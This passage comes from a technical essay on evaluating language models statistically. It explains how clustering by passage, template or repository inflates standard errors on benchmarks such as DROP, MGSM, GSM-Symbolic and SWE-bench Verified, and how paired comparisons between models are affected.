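| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 | 2,890 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 | 710 | 0.28 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but roughly a third of the effective sample size. DROP's larger clusters and higher within-passage correlation both contribute to this. The design effect would be about 2.3 with DROP's correlation and RACE-H's 3.3 questions per passage, and about 2.4 with RACE-H's correlation and DROP's 16.4 questions per passage.

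These correlations depend on the model as well as the questions. A newer model that gets nearly everything right might have its few errors scattered across passages or concentrated in a few badly written ones. The 2024 figures give reason to expect substantial clustering on DROP and MGSM, but an analyst with a newer model should recompute the correlations.

The correlation for DROP is also the least reliable of the three, because it assumes that all passages have the same number of questions. Workers could choose which of their five passages to write about, so some passages probably have many more questions than others. With unequal clusters, the relevant cluster size is $\sum_c n_c^2/n$, which is larger than the average. If the standard deviation of the number of questions per passage were half the average, the same design effect would imply a correlation of 0.43, and if it were equal to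 the average, the correlation would be 0.26. The design effect and effective sample size do not depend on this assumption, since they are calculated directly from the two standard errors.

Even the exact formula for unequal clusters can fail when a cluster's size is related to its scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) applies a similar formula to thresholds estimated from clustered data. In its example, where larger clusters tended to have lower scores, the formula predicted that clustering would multiply the standard deviation by 5.55, but resampling gave 4.46. The prediction was accurate to about 2% in synthetic data with the same cluster sizes but no such relationship. DROP could have the same problem, because workers had a reason to favour passages on which BiDAF failed easily.

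MGSM avoids this difficulty because every cluster has ten questions. Every problem also appears in every language, so a model's weakness in Swahili lowers each problem's total by about the same amount and hardly affects the clustered standard error. The standard error therefore measures uncertainty about the model's score on new problems in these ten languages, but not about its score in an eleventh.

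### What cancels when two models read the same passage

It is tempting to take a design effect from the table and apply it to the gap between two models. To see why this is wrong, write model A's score on question $i$, which belongs to passage $c$, as

$$s_{A,i} = \mu_A + u_c + w_{A,c} + e_{A,i}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the model's average over the wider population of questions. The passage difficulty $u_c$ is the same for every model and is negative for a confusing passage. The model-by-passage effect $w_{A,c}$ is how much better or worse A does on this passage than its average and the passage's difficulty predict. The residual $e_{A,i}$ contains everything specific to the question, including its own difficulty and the randomness of the answer.

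Two questions on the same passage share both $u_c$ and $w_{A,c}$, so both effects contribute to the clustering of a single score. Subtracting model B's score gives

$$d_i = (\mu_A-\mu_B) + (w_{A,c}-w_{B,c}) + (e_{A,i}-e_{B,i})$$

The common difficulty $u_c$ has dropped out, but the model-by-passage effects remain, and every question on the passage shares them. Some DROP questions, for example, need a little knowledge of sport. A model that applies the wrong scoring rules for American football could get several questions on one game summary wrong, while the other model gets none wrong.

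The intraclass correlation for single scores is a poor guide to how much clustering remains in paired differences. Suppose each model's scores have a variance of 0.20, with 0.08 from common passage difficulty, 0.02 from the model-by-passage effect and 0.10 from the residual, of which 0.02 is question difficulty that both models share. The intraclass correlation is then 0.5 for single scores and 0.2 for paired differences. If all of the common passage difficulty were instead shared difficulty of individual questions, the correlation would drop to 0.1 for single scores but stay at 0.2 for differences. Pairing can therefore raise the intraclass correlation as well as lower it, because it also removes shared question difficulty, which makes scores within a passage less alike.

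If two models' scores have equal variances, correlation $r$ with each other and unrelated model-by-passage effects, the intraclass correlation of their differences is at most $\rho/(1-r)$, where $\rho$ is the single-score intraclass correlation. With $r = 0.5$, the value implied by Wang's rule, this limit is about 0.18 for RACE-H and 0.56 for MGSM. An unclustered paired test at the 5% level would then have a false-positive rate between 5% and 10% on RACE-H, and between 5% and 43% on MGSM. On DROP the limit is above 1, so it doesn't restrict the correlation.

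*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, confuses the error in a single score with the error in the difference between two scores. It has about 45 questions for each underlying engineering rule, and the intraclass correlation of single scores is about 0.9. This gives a design effect of roughly 40, which widens a model's confidence interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. The paper concludes that three leading models, all within a point of one another, are not statistically separable. That may be true, but a single-score interval can't establish it, because much of its width may come from rules that are hard for all three models.

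*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individuals by name, has 120 prompts with 20 answers each, five from each of four models, and a design effect of 5.9. The paper notes that applying this correction to a comparison between models would adjust the standard error in the wrong direction, because every model answers every prompt. This is right for the prompt difficulty that the models share, but the five answers one model gives to a prompt also share a model-by-prompt effect, so pairing doesn't make them independent.

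### Testlets

Educational testing researchers call a group of questions on one passage a "testlet" and have studied how to analyse such groups. Their standard statistical framework, item response theory, predicts each answer from the examinee's ability and the question's properties. The usual models assume that, given these, answers to different questions are independent. *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) notes that answers to questions on one reading passage tend to violate this assumption by remaining correlated even among examinees of equal ability.

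The usual remedy is a model that, according to *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013), Bradlow, Wainer and Wang proposed in 1999. They gave a reading section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, as an example of a testlet. In one common form, the probability that examinee $m$ answers question $i$ on passage $c$ correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-a_i\left(\theta_m-b_i-\gamma_{m,c}\right)\right]}$$

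where $\theta_m$ is ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ measures how sharply the question separates strong examinees from weak ones. The testlet effect $\gamma_{m,c}$ is specific to one examinee and one passage. *Using JAGS for Bayesian Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* (2017) treats it as a random draw from a normal distribution whose variance can differ between testlets.

Because $b_i$ already accounts for how hard a passage is for everyone, $\gamma_{m,c}$ captures only how unusually well or badly this examinee does on this passage. It corresponds to the model-by-passage effect $w_{A,c}$, with the opposite sign, and is the part that remains in a paired difference. Testing researchers considered this effect important enough in human readers to build a separate family of statistical models for it. We can't infer its size in language models from its size in people, because language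 models may fail on a passage for different reasons.

### The clustered standard error of a difference

An analyst can compute the right standard error without estimating any of these effects. Miller's clustered formula for paired differences is

$$SE_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\left(\sum_{i\text{ in }c}(d_i-\bar d)\right)^2}$$

This is the clustered formula for a single score, with paired differences in place of scores. Each $d_i$ already excludes difficulty common to both models, and the passage totals include any model-by-passage effects. Like other clustered standard errors, this one needs many passages to be reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that even clustered normal intervals have the wrong coverage when there is little data.

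In the earlier example, A solves 700 of 1,000 questions and B solves 670. Suppose the questions come from 100 passages with ten questions each. The table shows how the result depends on the intraclass correlation of the differences. The last column gives the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% paired test that ignores the passages.

| Intraclass correlation of differences | Standard error of the gap | z | p-value | False positives if passages are ignored |
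|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 points | 2.07 | 0.038 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.74 points | 1.72 | 0.085 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 1.99 points | 1.51 | 0.13 | 16% |
| 0.20 | 2.42 points | 1.24 | 0.22 | 24% |

Any correlation above about 0.013 would make the lead non-significant. A correlation of 0.05, for example, means that A's underlying lead over B varies between passages with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so A might be 13 points ahead on one passage and 7 behind on another. This would be hard to spot by eye, because the number of questions A wins on a passage, minus the number B wins, would have a standard deviation of 1.74 instead of 1.45. McNemar's test has the same problem, because it treats every disagreement as an independent coin toss.

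There is a shortcut for readers who have only the two clustered standard errors and a correlation:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

With clustered errors and equal-sized passages, $r$ must be the correlation between the models' average scores on each passage. Published correlations usually compare scores question by question. In the first numerical example above, with 16 questions per passage, the correlation is 0.5 across questions and 0.76 across passages. Using 0.5 would make the standard error 46% too large. The shortcut gives Miller's 1.7-point error for the invented models Galleon and Dreadnought on MGSM when $r$ is the listed correlation of 0.37. For real models, working from the individual score differences is safer.

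### A mixed model that assumes the problem away

Analysts comparing many models at once often fit a mixed model, which estimates all the models' averages together and treats passages and questions as random effects. The version that Mandujano Reyes recommends in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* is

$$s_{m,i} = \mu + \alpha_m + u_c + \delta_i + \epsilon_{m,i}$$

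where $\alpha_m$ is the effect of model $m$, $u_c$ is a passage effect and $\delta_i$ is a question effect. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes both $u_c$ and $\delta_i$. What remains is $\alpha_A-\alpha_B$ plus residuals that the model assumes to be independent. The standard error of a gap will therefore be close to the unclustered paired one, however strongly the real differences cluster.

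On the 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, the mixed model gave a standard error of 1.30 points for a gap, and the unclustered paired test gave 1.28. This agreement shows that the mixed model handles pairing correctly, but it isn't evidence that the differences are independent within a subject. Mandujano Reyes also describes Miller's clustered formula for differences as the two-model case of the mixed model. That is true only if the differences within a cluster are uncorrelated, in which case the clustered formula isn't needed.

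The fix is to add a random effect for every combination of model and passage, written `(1 | cluster:model)` in the R package lme4. The question effect has to stay in the regression too. When Mandujano Reyes first left it out, the standard error rose to 1.57 points, about what an unpaired test gives.

### Evidence on the clustering of differences

No one appears to have published how much paired differences between language models cluster on DROP, RACE-H or MGSM. A few studies of other tasks give some idea of the range of model-by-passage effects in practice.

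The closest example comes from Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), who compared search methods that find relevant text for a language model in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* They scored each query under both methods and resampled whole documents to get confidence intervals. On QASPER, which has 4,303 questions on 1,508 scientific papers, their published intervals and effect sizes imply clustered standard errors only about 5% to 10% larger than naive ones. They say that ignoring the grouping would overstate QASPER's effective sample size about threefold, but that would be true only if the difference between methods were identical for every question on the same paper. On a second collection, with 951 queries on 184 Wikipedia articles, the clustered standard errors are about 0.92 to 1.16 times the naive ones across four comparisons. These ratios are approximate because the effect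 sizes are rounded. Clustering has a mild effect on QASPER partly because there are fewer than three questions per paper. The same correlation would matter more on DROP, which has 16 questions per passage.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares four language models by judging their research proposals in pairs, with six pairs for each of 200 shared sets of background literature. Resampling whole sets rather than individual pairs made the confidence intervals for the models' relative abilities 11% to 27% wider. The models' ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples, so the correction did not change the conclusion.

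*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect for paired comparisons on clustered items. At a nominal 5% level, intervals that treated the items as independent wrongly rejected the null hypothesis 38% to 46% of the time. That corresponds to a standard error too small by a factor of about 2.2 to 2.7. Resampling whole clusters reduced the rate to just under 9%.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the intraclass correlation of paired differences on the full MMLU-Pro, using its 14 subjects as clusters. For nine pairs of models with adjacent ranks, the median was 0.001. The largest was 0.036, for the models ranked fourth and fifth, whose gap of 6.6 points came mainly from certain subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, even that small correlation gives a design effect of 31.5, which reduces the pair's z statistic from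 roughly 15 to 2.6.

A subject is a much broader grouping than a passage, so these values can't replace the missing ones for reading tests. The case for treating subjects as fixed is also stronger. Someone who wants to know which model is better across these 14 subjects can treat a lead in chemistry as part of the difference being measured, so they don't need the subject-level correction. Few people care about the particular 588 passages in DROP, so a claim that one model reads better than another needs standard errors clustered by passage.

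## Questions generated from the same template

Clusters built from a shared passage or a translated problem have about ten questions each, but a cluster built from a template can have thousands. A template is a question with blanks and rules for filling them in. For example, "[Name] has $x$ apples and gives a third of them to a friend. How many are left?" is a template in which $x$ must be a multiple of 3. Each way of filling in the blanks makes a new question with its own answer. But a model that gets the question right with 12 apples will probably get it right with 45, so a thousand variants provide far less information than a thousand unrelated questions.

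In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates. For each problem they marked the names and numbers that could change, set a range of values for each, and added conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as divisibility. They generated 50 variants per template and arranged the 5,000 questions into 50 test sets, each with one variant of every template.

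The model Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. This gap is smaller than chance alone would produce with unrelated questions, although Mirzadeh and colleagues took such variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. For a model with 80% accuracy, the best and worst of 50 independent sets of 100 questions would typically differ by about 18 points. The spread is smaller here because all 50 sets use the same 100 templates. It therefore measures the effect of changing names and numbers, not how the score would change with 100 different templates.

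### One hundred problems from fewer templates

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much the choice of templates matters for one small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. GSM-Symbolic has 250 templates because the original 100 problems also have harder versions. The model answered 20 variants of each template 64 times. Qiu then simulated evaluations by drawing 100 problems, with 16 answers to each, and taking the average success rate as the score. The designs varied the number of templates but kept the same mix of difficulty levels. The table shows the results of 1,000 draws for each design.

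| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the naive 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The naive standard error is about 3.4 points in every row because the formula ignores which problems share a template. The true standard error more than triples from the first row to the last. If the estimates were normally distributed with the true standard errors, the naive interval would have coverage of 99%, 91%, 69% and 53%, so the wrong standard error explains nearly all of the lost coverage.

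In the first row, the naive standard error is too large because the target is the model's score on the pool of 250 templates, and an evaluation with 100 of them already includes much of that pool. For a claim about templates outside the pool, 3.4 points would be closer to the correct standard error.

These errors apply to a single score. Qiu concludes that with ten templates, a gap of 10 points or more between two models can be noise. That is certainly true if each model gets its own random draw, because the standard error of the gap is then about 13 points. If both models answer the same 100 problems, the template difficulty they share cancels out, and an experiment with one model can't show how much clustering remains in the differences.

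### Correcting the interval with pilot data

To correct the naive interval, Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation from a pilot and tested the correction on other problems. The pilot used 15 of the original problems, with four variants of each of their 40 templates. The median estimate was $\rho = 0.74$. With ten variants per template, the standard error should grow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(10-1)\times 0.74} = \sqrt{7.66} \approx 2.8$$

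The design effect is 7.66, so 100 problems from ten templates provide about as much information as 13 independent problems. Multiplying the naive estimate of 3.4 points by the square root of the design effect gives 9.4 points, compared with a measured 9.2. On the three designs with fewer than 100 templates, the corrected intervals had coverage of 0.93 to 0.98.

A clustered standard error needs only the evaluation's own data, but a pilot is useful when there are few templates. In the table, resampling whole templates works well with 50 of them but reaches coverage of only 0.85 with ten. Ten templates spread over three difficulty levels leave three or four per level, too few to estimate how much templates differ. A pilot provides that estimate from data outside the evaluation.

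The measured standard deviations in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 3.5, which seems to contradict the 2.8. The discrepancy comes from the finite pool. Suppose that, at one difficulty level, an evaluation draws $t$ of $T$ templates and $V$ of the $N$ variants of each. The variance of the score is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{t} + \left(1-\frac{V}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma_w^2}{tV} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{tV}$$

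where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between templates, $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between variants of one template, and $\sigma_a^2$ the answer noise in a problem's score. The factor $1-t/T$ shrinks the first term when an evaluation uses a large share of the templates. This makes the 100-template design unusually precise and barely affects the ten-template one, so the ratio between them is larger than 2.8. The full formula predicted a ratio of 3.49, and Qiu measured 3.52 on problems outside the pilot. The naive standard error doesn't include the finite-pool reduction, so 2.8 is the right factor for widening a naive interval.

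Only the last two terms shrink as $V$ grows. With 20 templates and $\rho = 0.74$, going from five to ten variants of each template lowers the standard deviation by about 2%.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 46 model configurations and 15 languages. With 20 variants per template, the standard error of one model's score in one language was 7.3 points for 10 templates and 2.3 points for 100. Differences between templates made up 93% of the variance, so even unlimited extra variants of the same templates would reduce the standard error by only 3.4%. Halving the 2.3-point error would take about 400 templates.

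Their figures imply an average intraclass correlation of about 0.4 for single answers. Qiu's value is higher partly because Qiu averaged 16 answers to each problem. Averaging removes most of the answer noise, so the variants of a template look more alike. An estimate of $\rho$ is therefore valid only for the number of answers per problem used to compute it.

It may not carry over to another model either, as Qiu points out. Small pilots are also unreliable. With six original problems, the error in the predicted ratio for the ten-template design mostly ranged from −38% to +20%, compared with −11% to +16% for 15 problems. The 15-problem pilot needed 2,560 model answers, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so it is worth running only if many evaluations will use the result. (The correction also worked on coding tasks grouped by repository, though a check on MATH-500 showed that a good fit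 doesn't prove that questions share a source.)

### When one success in 16 attempts is enough

The results so far use pass@1, the average success rate per attempt. Another common score, pass@16, counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Qiu's correction fails for pass@16, where the widened interval had coverage of 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with 10.

The estimate of $\rho$ had a median of 0.28 but ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 depending on which problems were in the pilot. An estimate of zero does not widen the interval at all. Pass@16 probably contributes to this spread because of how it transforms success rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability $x$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-x)^{16}$, which is 97% for $x = 0.2$, 56% for $x = 0.05$ and 15% for $x = 0.01$. Templates that the model solves 20% and 90% of the time therefore have almost the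 same pass@16, and most of the variation between templates comes from a few very hard ones. A pilot with 15 original problems may include hardly any of those.

Qiu suggests two causes but can't fully separate them. The pilot may be too small, since increasing it to 24 problems raised coverage to 0.88 and 0.82. The simple factor may also leave out features of the sampling design that matter more for pass@16. Testing the second explanation would require a pass@16 version of the variance formula, but 16 attempts give only one yes-or-no result per problem, so a hard variant can't be distinguished from an unlucky set of attempts. Qiu advises flagging pass@16 intervals as uncalibrated, which seems right until someone validates a better correction.

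Qiu's first analysis overstated how well the correction for pass@16 worked. It split the templates into pilot and test sets separately within each difficulty level, so no template was in both sets. But an easy template and a hard one can come from the same original problem, and in each split, 28 to 37 original problems had templates in both sets. The pilot set therefore contained information about how hard the test problems were.

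When Qiu split the data by original problem, the pass@1 results hardly changed. For pass@16, the median $\rho$ fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and coverage with ten templates fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Some of this drop may be because the new pilot had 15 distinct problems, while the old one had about 35. If a benchmark mixes difficulty levels, clustering standard errors by original problem is safer than clustering by template, which leaves out the covariance between versions of the same problem.

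### How much differences cluster by template

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) measures clustering in paired differences, which is rarely done. Schröder trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict what short Lua programs would print, in four separate runs of three rounds each. The test had 889 programs from 25 templates. In one run, the third-round model solved 93 programs that the second-round model had missed, and missed 39 that the second-round model had solved. An exact one-sided sign test, which treats the programs as independent, gave a p-value of 0.0000015. The third round's gain was significant by this test in all four runs.

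With clustering by template, only one of the four 95% intervals for the gain excluded zero. In the run with 93 wins and 39 losses, the gain was 6.1 points. Schröder's published bounds imply that clustering raised the standard error of this gain from 1.3 to 3.9 points, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.13. Across the four runs, the implied design effect for the gain ranged from about 3 to 9.

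Both models in each comparison answered the same programs, so this clustering remained after shared difficulty had cancelled out. It probably arises because each template tests a function from Lua's standard library. A round of training that teaches the model one function can improve its answers to all of that template's programs, and a template has about 36 programs on average.

The unclustered test would be roughly right for new programs from the same 25 templates, but a claim about Lua programs in general needs the clustered interval. In a later test with 2,340 programs from 78 templates, the third round added 2.9 points on average over the four runs, with a clustered interval from 1.1 to 5.0. This suggests that the improvement was real and that the first test had too few templates to establish it.

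Templates also affect a comparison between two versions of the same questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of 25 models did better on the original GSM8K problems than on a typical set of variants, and suggested that the originals may have leaked into training data. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison for 20 of the models and resampled whole templates to get p-values. The difference was significant for only eight, even before any correction for multiple comparisons. Having 50 variants per template makes the score on the variants precise, but the score on the originals still comes from only 100 problems.

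This doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a test on 100 templates can easily miss a modest drop. But the count of 21 out of 25 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models answered the same originals. If those were slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would do better on them. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers. After they controlled for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

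Enevoldsen and colleagues estimated the drop jointly across models and languages and reported a p-value below $10^{-15}$. Their mixed model allows some templates to be harder than others, but it has no term for an original problem being unusually easy compared with its own variants. Every model that answered such a problem shares this effect, so the p-value is probably much too small.

### Testing the leaders on DiagnosticIQ

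*DiagnosticIQ* generates its questions from 118 rules that engineers wrote for equipment such as boilers and chillers. A rule links sensor readings to maintenance actions. For each rule, a program lists the combinations of readings that would trigger it, then pairs each combination with a correct action and various wrong ones. Of the 6,690 questions, 5,180 ask for the correct action.

The paper's intraclass correlation of about 0.9 widened the single-score interval to ±7.5 points and implies an effective sample size of only about 130. That correlation looks too high for individual questions. The standard deviation of accuracy between rules is 0.222 on average, which is a variance of about 0.05. A 0/1 score has a variance of 0.19 at 75% accuracy and 0.25 at most, so the correlation between two questions on the same rule should be roughly 0.2.

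A value near 0.9 is about what one would expect for the reliability of a rule's average over its 45 or so questions:

$$\frac{45\rho}{1+44\rho} = \frac{45\times 0.2}{1+44\times 0.2} \approx 0.92$$

If the paper used that quantity by mistake, the design effect is about 10 rather than 40, the effective sample size is about 530, and the interval is about ±4 points, which is still more than three times as wide as the naive interval.

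Comparing two models requires the design effect of the differences between their scores. The paper compares the top two models on the 5,180 questions, first treating each question as one observation and then treating each rule's average as one observation.

| Paired test | Observations | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By question | 5,180 | 1.43 | 0.154 |
| By rule | 116 | 0.66 | 0.507 |

Neither test finds a significant difference, so accounting for clustering didn't change the result, but it reduced the t statistic by a factor of about 2.2. The two tests weight the rules slightly differently. If the gap is similar in both, the design effect of the difference is about 5. A design effect of 40 would have reduced the statistic to 0.23.

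Clustering matters more for the leaders' scores on all 6,690 questions, where Claude Opus 4.6 has 77.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 75.9%. An unpaired naive test gives a p-value of 0.012, and Wang's rule for the paired standard error would make it smaller. The two models' question-level intervals overlap slightly by the paper's own figures, although an appendix says they don't and treats the lead as statistically distinguishable for that reason. If the differences on the full set have the same design effect of about 5, the standard error of the gap is roughly 1.1 points and the p-value is about 0.10. Claude's lead is therefore significant if the questions are independent, but probably not once the analysis groups them by rule.

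## Coding tasks from a few repositories

Bug reports about one piece of software have much less in common than variants of one template, so it is less obvious that their grouping needs a correction. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark from 2024, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). Each task gives an AI system a bug report and the code from before the fix. The system succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. By 2026 the benchmark had a poor reputation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes its problems to leaked solutions and tests that reject correct answers, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed".

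It is still a good test case for statistics because many systems' results on each task are public. Qiu analysed 129 of these submissions. The median intraclass correlation was 0.034, meaning that differences between repositories accounted for 3.4% of the variance in task scores. The corresponding figure for the templates of GSM-Symbolic was 0.74. Qiu also sorted the tasks into three difficulty levels by how many of the other systems solved them. Accounting for difficulty lowered the median to 0.012, so a large part of the correlation arises because some repositories have harder tasks than others.

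### Correlation within groups is not enough

Abadie and colleagues argue that whether standard errors need clustering depends on how researchers drew the sample from the target population and, in an experiment, how they assigned the treatments, rather than on such correlations. When every system attempts every task, treatment assignment isn't an issue, so the need for clustering depends only on how the tasks were sampled.

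Their simplest example is estimating a population average from a random sample of people. If researchers draw individuals at random, "there is no need to cluster". People in the same region tend to be similar, so clustering by region would increase the standard error and make the confidence interval too wide. Two people in the sample may happen to come from the same region and have similar values, but each was drawn independently, so the covariance between draws is zero. If researchers first pick a few regions and then sample people within them, the draws from one region all depend on that region having been picked, so their covariance is positive.

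Qiu found the same thing on SWE-bench Verified by simulating evaluations with 40 of the 500 tasks and checking how often naive 95% intervals contained the system's score on all 500. Coverage was 0.95 when the 40 tasks were drawn at random and 0.83 when they all came from one randomly chosen repository. The benchmark's tasks were equally correlated in both cases, and only the way of choosing the 40 differed.

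It is also a mistake to choose the clustered standard error just because it is much larger than the ordinary one. Abadie and colleagues estimated the relationship between college attendance and earnings from 2.6 million US census records. Clustering by state made the standard error more than 20 times as large. But the sample included every state, and their own estimator, which accounts for this, gave a standard error only about three times the ordinary one.

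MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, instead follow the older approach, which treats the data as one outcome of a random process that also generates the group effects. Under that approach, standard errors may need clustering by repository even when the tasks are a random sample. The disagreement matters less for benchmarks than it might seem, because assuming that the process could have generated different repositories amounts to choosing a wider target population.

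### Three claims about a score of 70%

If a system solves 70% of the 500 tasks, the naive standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/500}$, or 2.05 percentage points. Whether this is correct depends on the claim being made.

| The system's success rate on | What could have turned out differently | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These 500 tasks | Answers | Less than 2.05 points |
| New tasks from these 12 repositories | Answers and tasks | About 2.0 points |
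| Tasks from new repositories | Answers, tasks and repositories | About 4.7 points |

For a claim about these 500 tasks, or any other fixed set of questions, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the models' answers. The naive standard error is therefore too large, and there is no reason to cluster.

A claim about new tasks from the same 12 repositories doesn't need clustered standard errors either. The benchmark already includes all 12, so the choice of repositories adds no sampling error. If the new tasks are spread across the repositories in the same proportions as the benchmark's, the naive standard error is only about 2% too large. Clustering is also unnecessary for the gap between two systems, where an ordinary paired test or McNemar's test is fine.

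This claim depends on the new tasks being similar. According to OpenAI, experts reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks to select the 500, so new ones would have to pass a similar review. The share of tasks from each repository can also change. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a collection of newer tasks, has 85 from the plotting library Matplotlib and two from the algebra library SymPy, while SWE-bench Verified has 34 and 75. Reweighting the repository averages adjusts the score for a different mix.

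For a claim about new repositories, the choice of repositories adds to the variance. If the target population has $T$ repositories and the benchmark contains $G$ of them, drawn at random, then approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n} + \left(1-\frac{G}{T}\right)\rho\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_c n_c^2}{n^2}$$

The second term is zero when the benchmark contains every repository in the target population. When $T$ is very large, the formula gives the full clustered variance, which yields the standard error of 4.7 points in the table. With 24 repositories in the target population, the standard error would be about 3.6 points. Abadie and colleagues handle such intermediate cases similarly, by averaging two variances with weights that depend on the share of clusters in the sample.

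The 12 repositories are not a random sample. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that they are highly popular projects, which language models have probably seen in training. The benchmark might therefore be easier than equally complex private code. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, the best system solved 22.96% of tasks from the original SWE-bench repositories and 18.89% of tasks from other repositories. This gap is in the expected direction, but it could be noise, because the first figure comes from 216 tasks and has a naive standard error of 2.9 points.

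### One repository has almost half the tasks

How can a correlation of 0.034 more than double the standard error? *SWE-ABS* (2026), which adds stricter tests to the benchmark, lists the number of tasks in each repository. The web framework Django has 231, and the other 11 have 75, 44, 34, 32, 22, 22, 19, 10, 8, 2 and 1. The cluster size that matters for the design effect is

$$\frac{\sum_c n_c^2}{n} = \frac{64{,}600}{500} = 129.2$$

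which gives a design effect of

$$1 + (129.2-1)\times 0.034 \approx 5.4$$

For a claim about new repositories, the 500 tasks provide about as much information as 93 independent ones. A test of whether a system's score equals a fixed figure would reject a correct figure about 40% of the time if it treated the tasks as independent.

Django accounts for 83% of the sum of squares. Each of its tasks has a small covariance with each of the other 230, and these covariances add up to more than the task's own variance. With 12 repositories of equal size, the design effect would be only 2.4. Deleting 156 Django tasks at random, which would leave 75 as in SymPy, would raise the effective sample size from 93 to about 131. Adding tasks to the existing repositories in the same proportions would help very little, because even with an unlimited number the standard error would be about 4.3 points.

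The correlation varies between systems, ranging from 0.024 to 0.049 for the middle half of the submissions, which gives design effects from 4.1 to 7.3. The correlation of 0.012 gives a design effect of 2.5 and a standard error of 3.3 points. That standard error is the better guide if the new repositories have the same mix of easy and hard tasks. All of these estimates come from the same 12 repositories, so more submissions would not make them much more reliable for repositories in general.

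Pairing removes the difficulty that two systems share, so 0.012 is also a reasonable starting estimate for the correlation of the differences between their scores. The correlation could be about twice that, because pairing also removes roughly half of the other variance. These values suggest a design effect between 2.5 and 4, though Qiu didn't measure it.

In an example from OpenAI, the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. By Wang's rule, the unclustered paired standard error of that gain is about 1.9 points, and the p-value is about 0.001. A design effect between 2.5 and 4 raises the p-value to between 0.04 and 0.11. The gain is clear for tasks from these repositories but borderline for coding tasks in general, even before considering leaked solutions.

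### When there are too few repositories

An analyst without Qiu's estimate of $\rho$ could compute a clustered standard error from one system's results, but it tends to be too small when there are few clusters. The formula uses the distance between each cluster's scores and the sample average, and each cluster's own scores shift that average towards them. If Django tasks are 10 points easier than the other tasks, they raise the benchmark average by 4.6 points, because they are 46% of the tasks, and so appear only 5.4 points easier than average. The formula then squares this difference, and $5.4^2$ is only 29% of $10^2$.

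With $G$ clusters of equal size, the estimated variance averages $1-1/G$ times the true variance. It also varies a lot from sample to sample, because it depends on only $G$ cluster averages. Qiu's 40-task evaluations show the combined effect. In the table, the standard deviations are relative to those for 40 random tasks, and the measured coverage is for 95% intervals from resampling whole repositories. The predicted coverage assumes that repository averages are independent and normally distributed.

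| Repositories × tasks | Relative standard deviation of the score | Measured coverage | Predicted coverage | Critical value from the t distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 2.36 |
| 4 × 10 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 3.18 |
| 2 × 20 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 12.7 |
| 1 × 40 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0 | None |

With one repository, every resample is the same repository again, so the interval has no width. The naive interval, with coverage of 0.83, is far better here than the supposedly more careful one. (The score itself varies less with one repository than with two because only three repositories have at least 40 tasks.)

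The last column shows the usual first remedy, which multiplies the variance by $G/(G-1)$ and replaces 1.96 with a critical value from the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. This works when clusters are similar in size, but the interval can be so wide that it is nearly useless. With two clusters, it extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Django causes another problem on the full benchmark. The next table shows the average fraction of the true variance that several estimators recover when the claim is about new repositories and $\rho = 0.034$.

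| Estimator | 12 equal repositories | Actual repository sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered formula | 92% | 51% |
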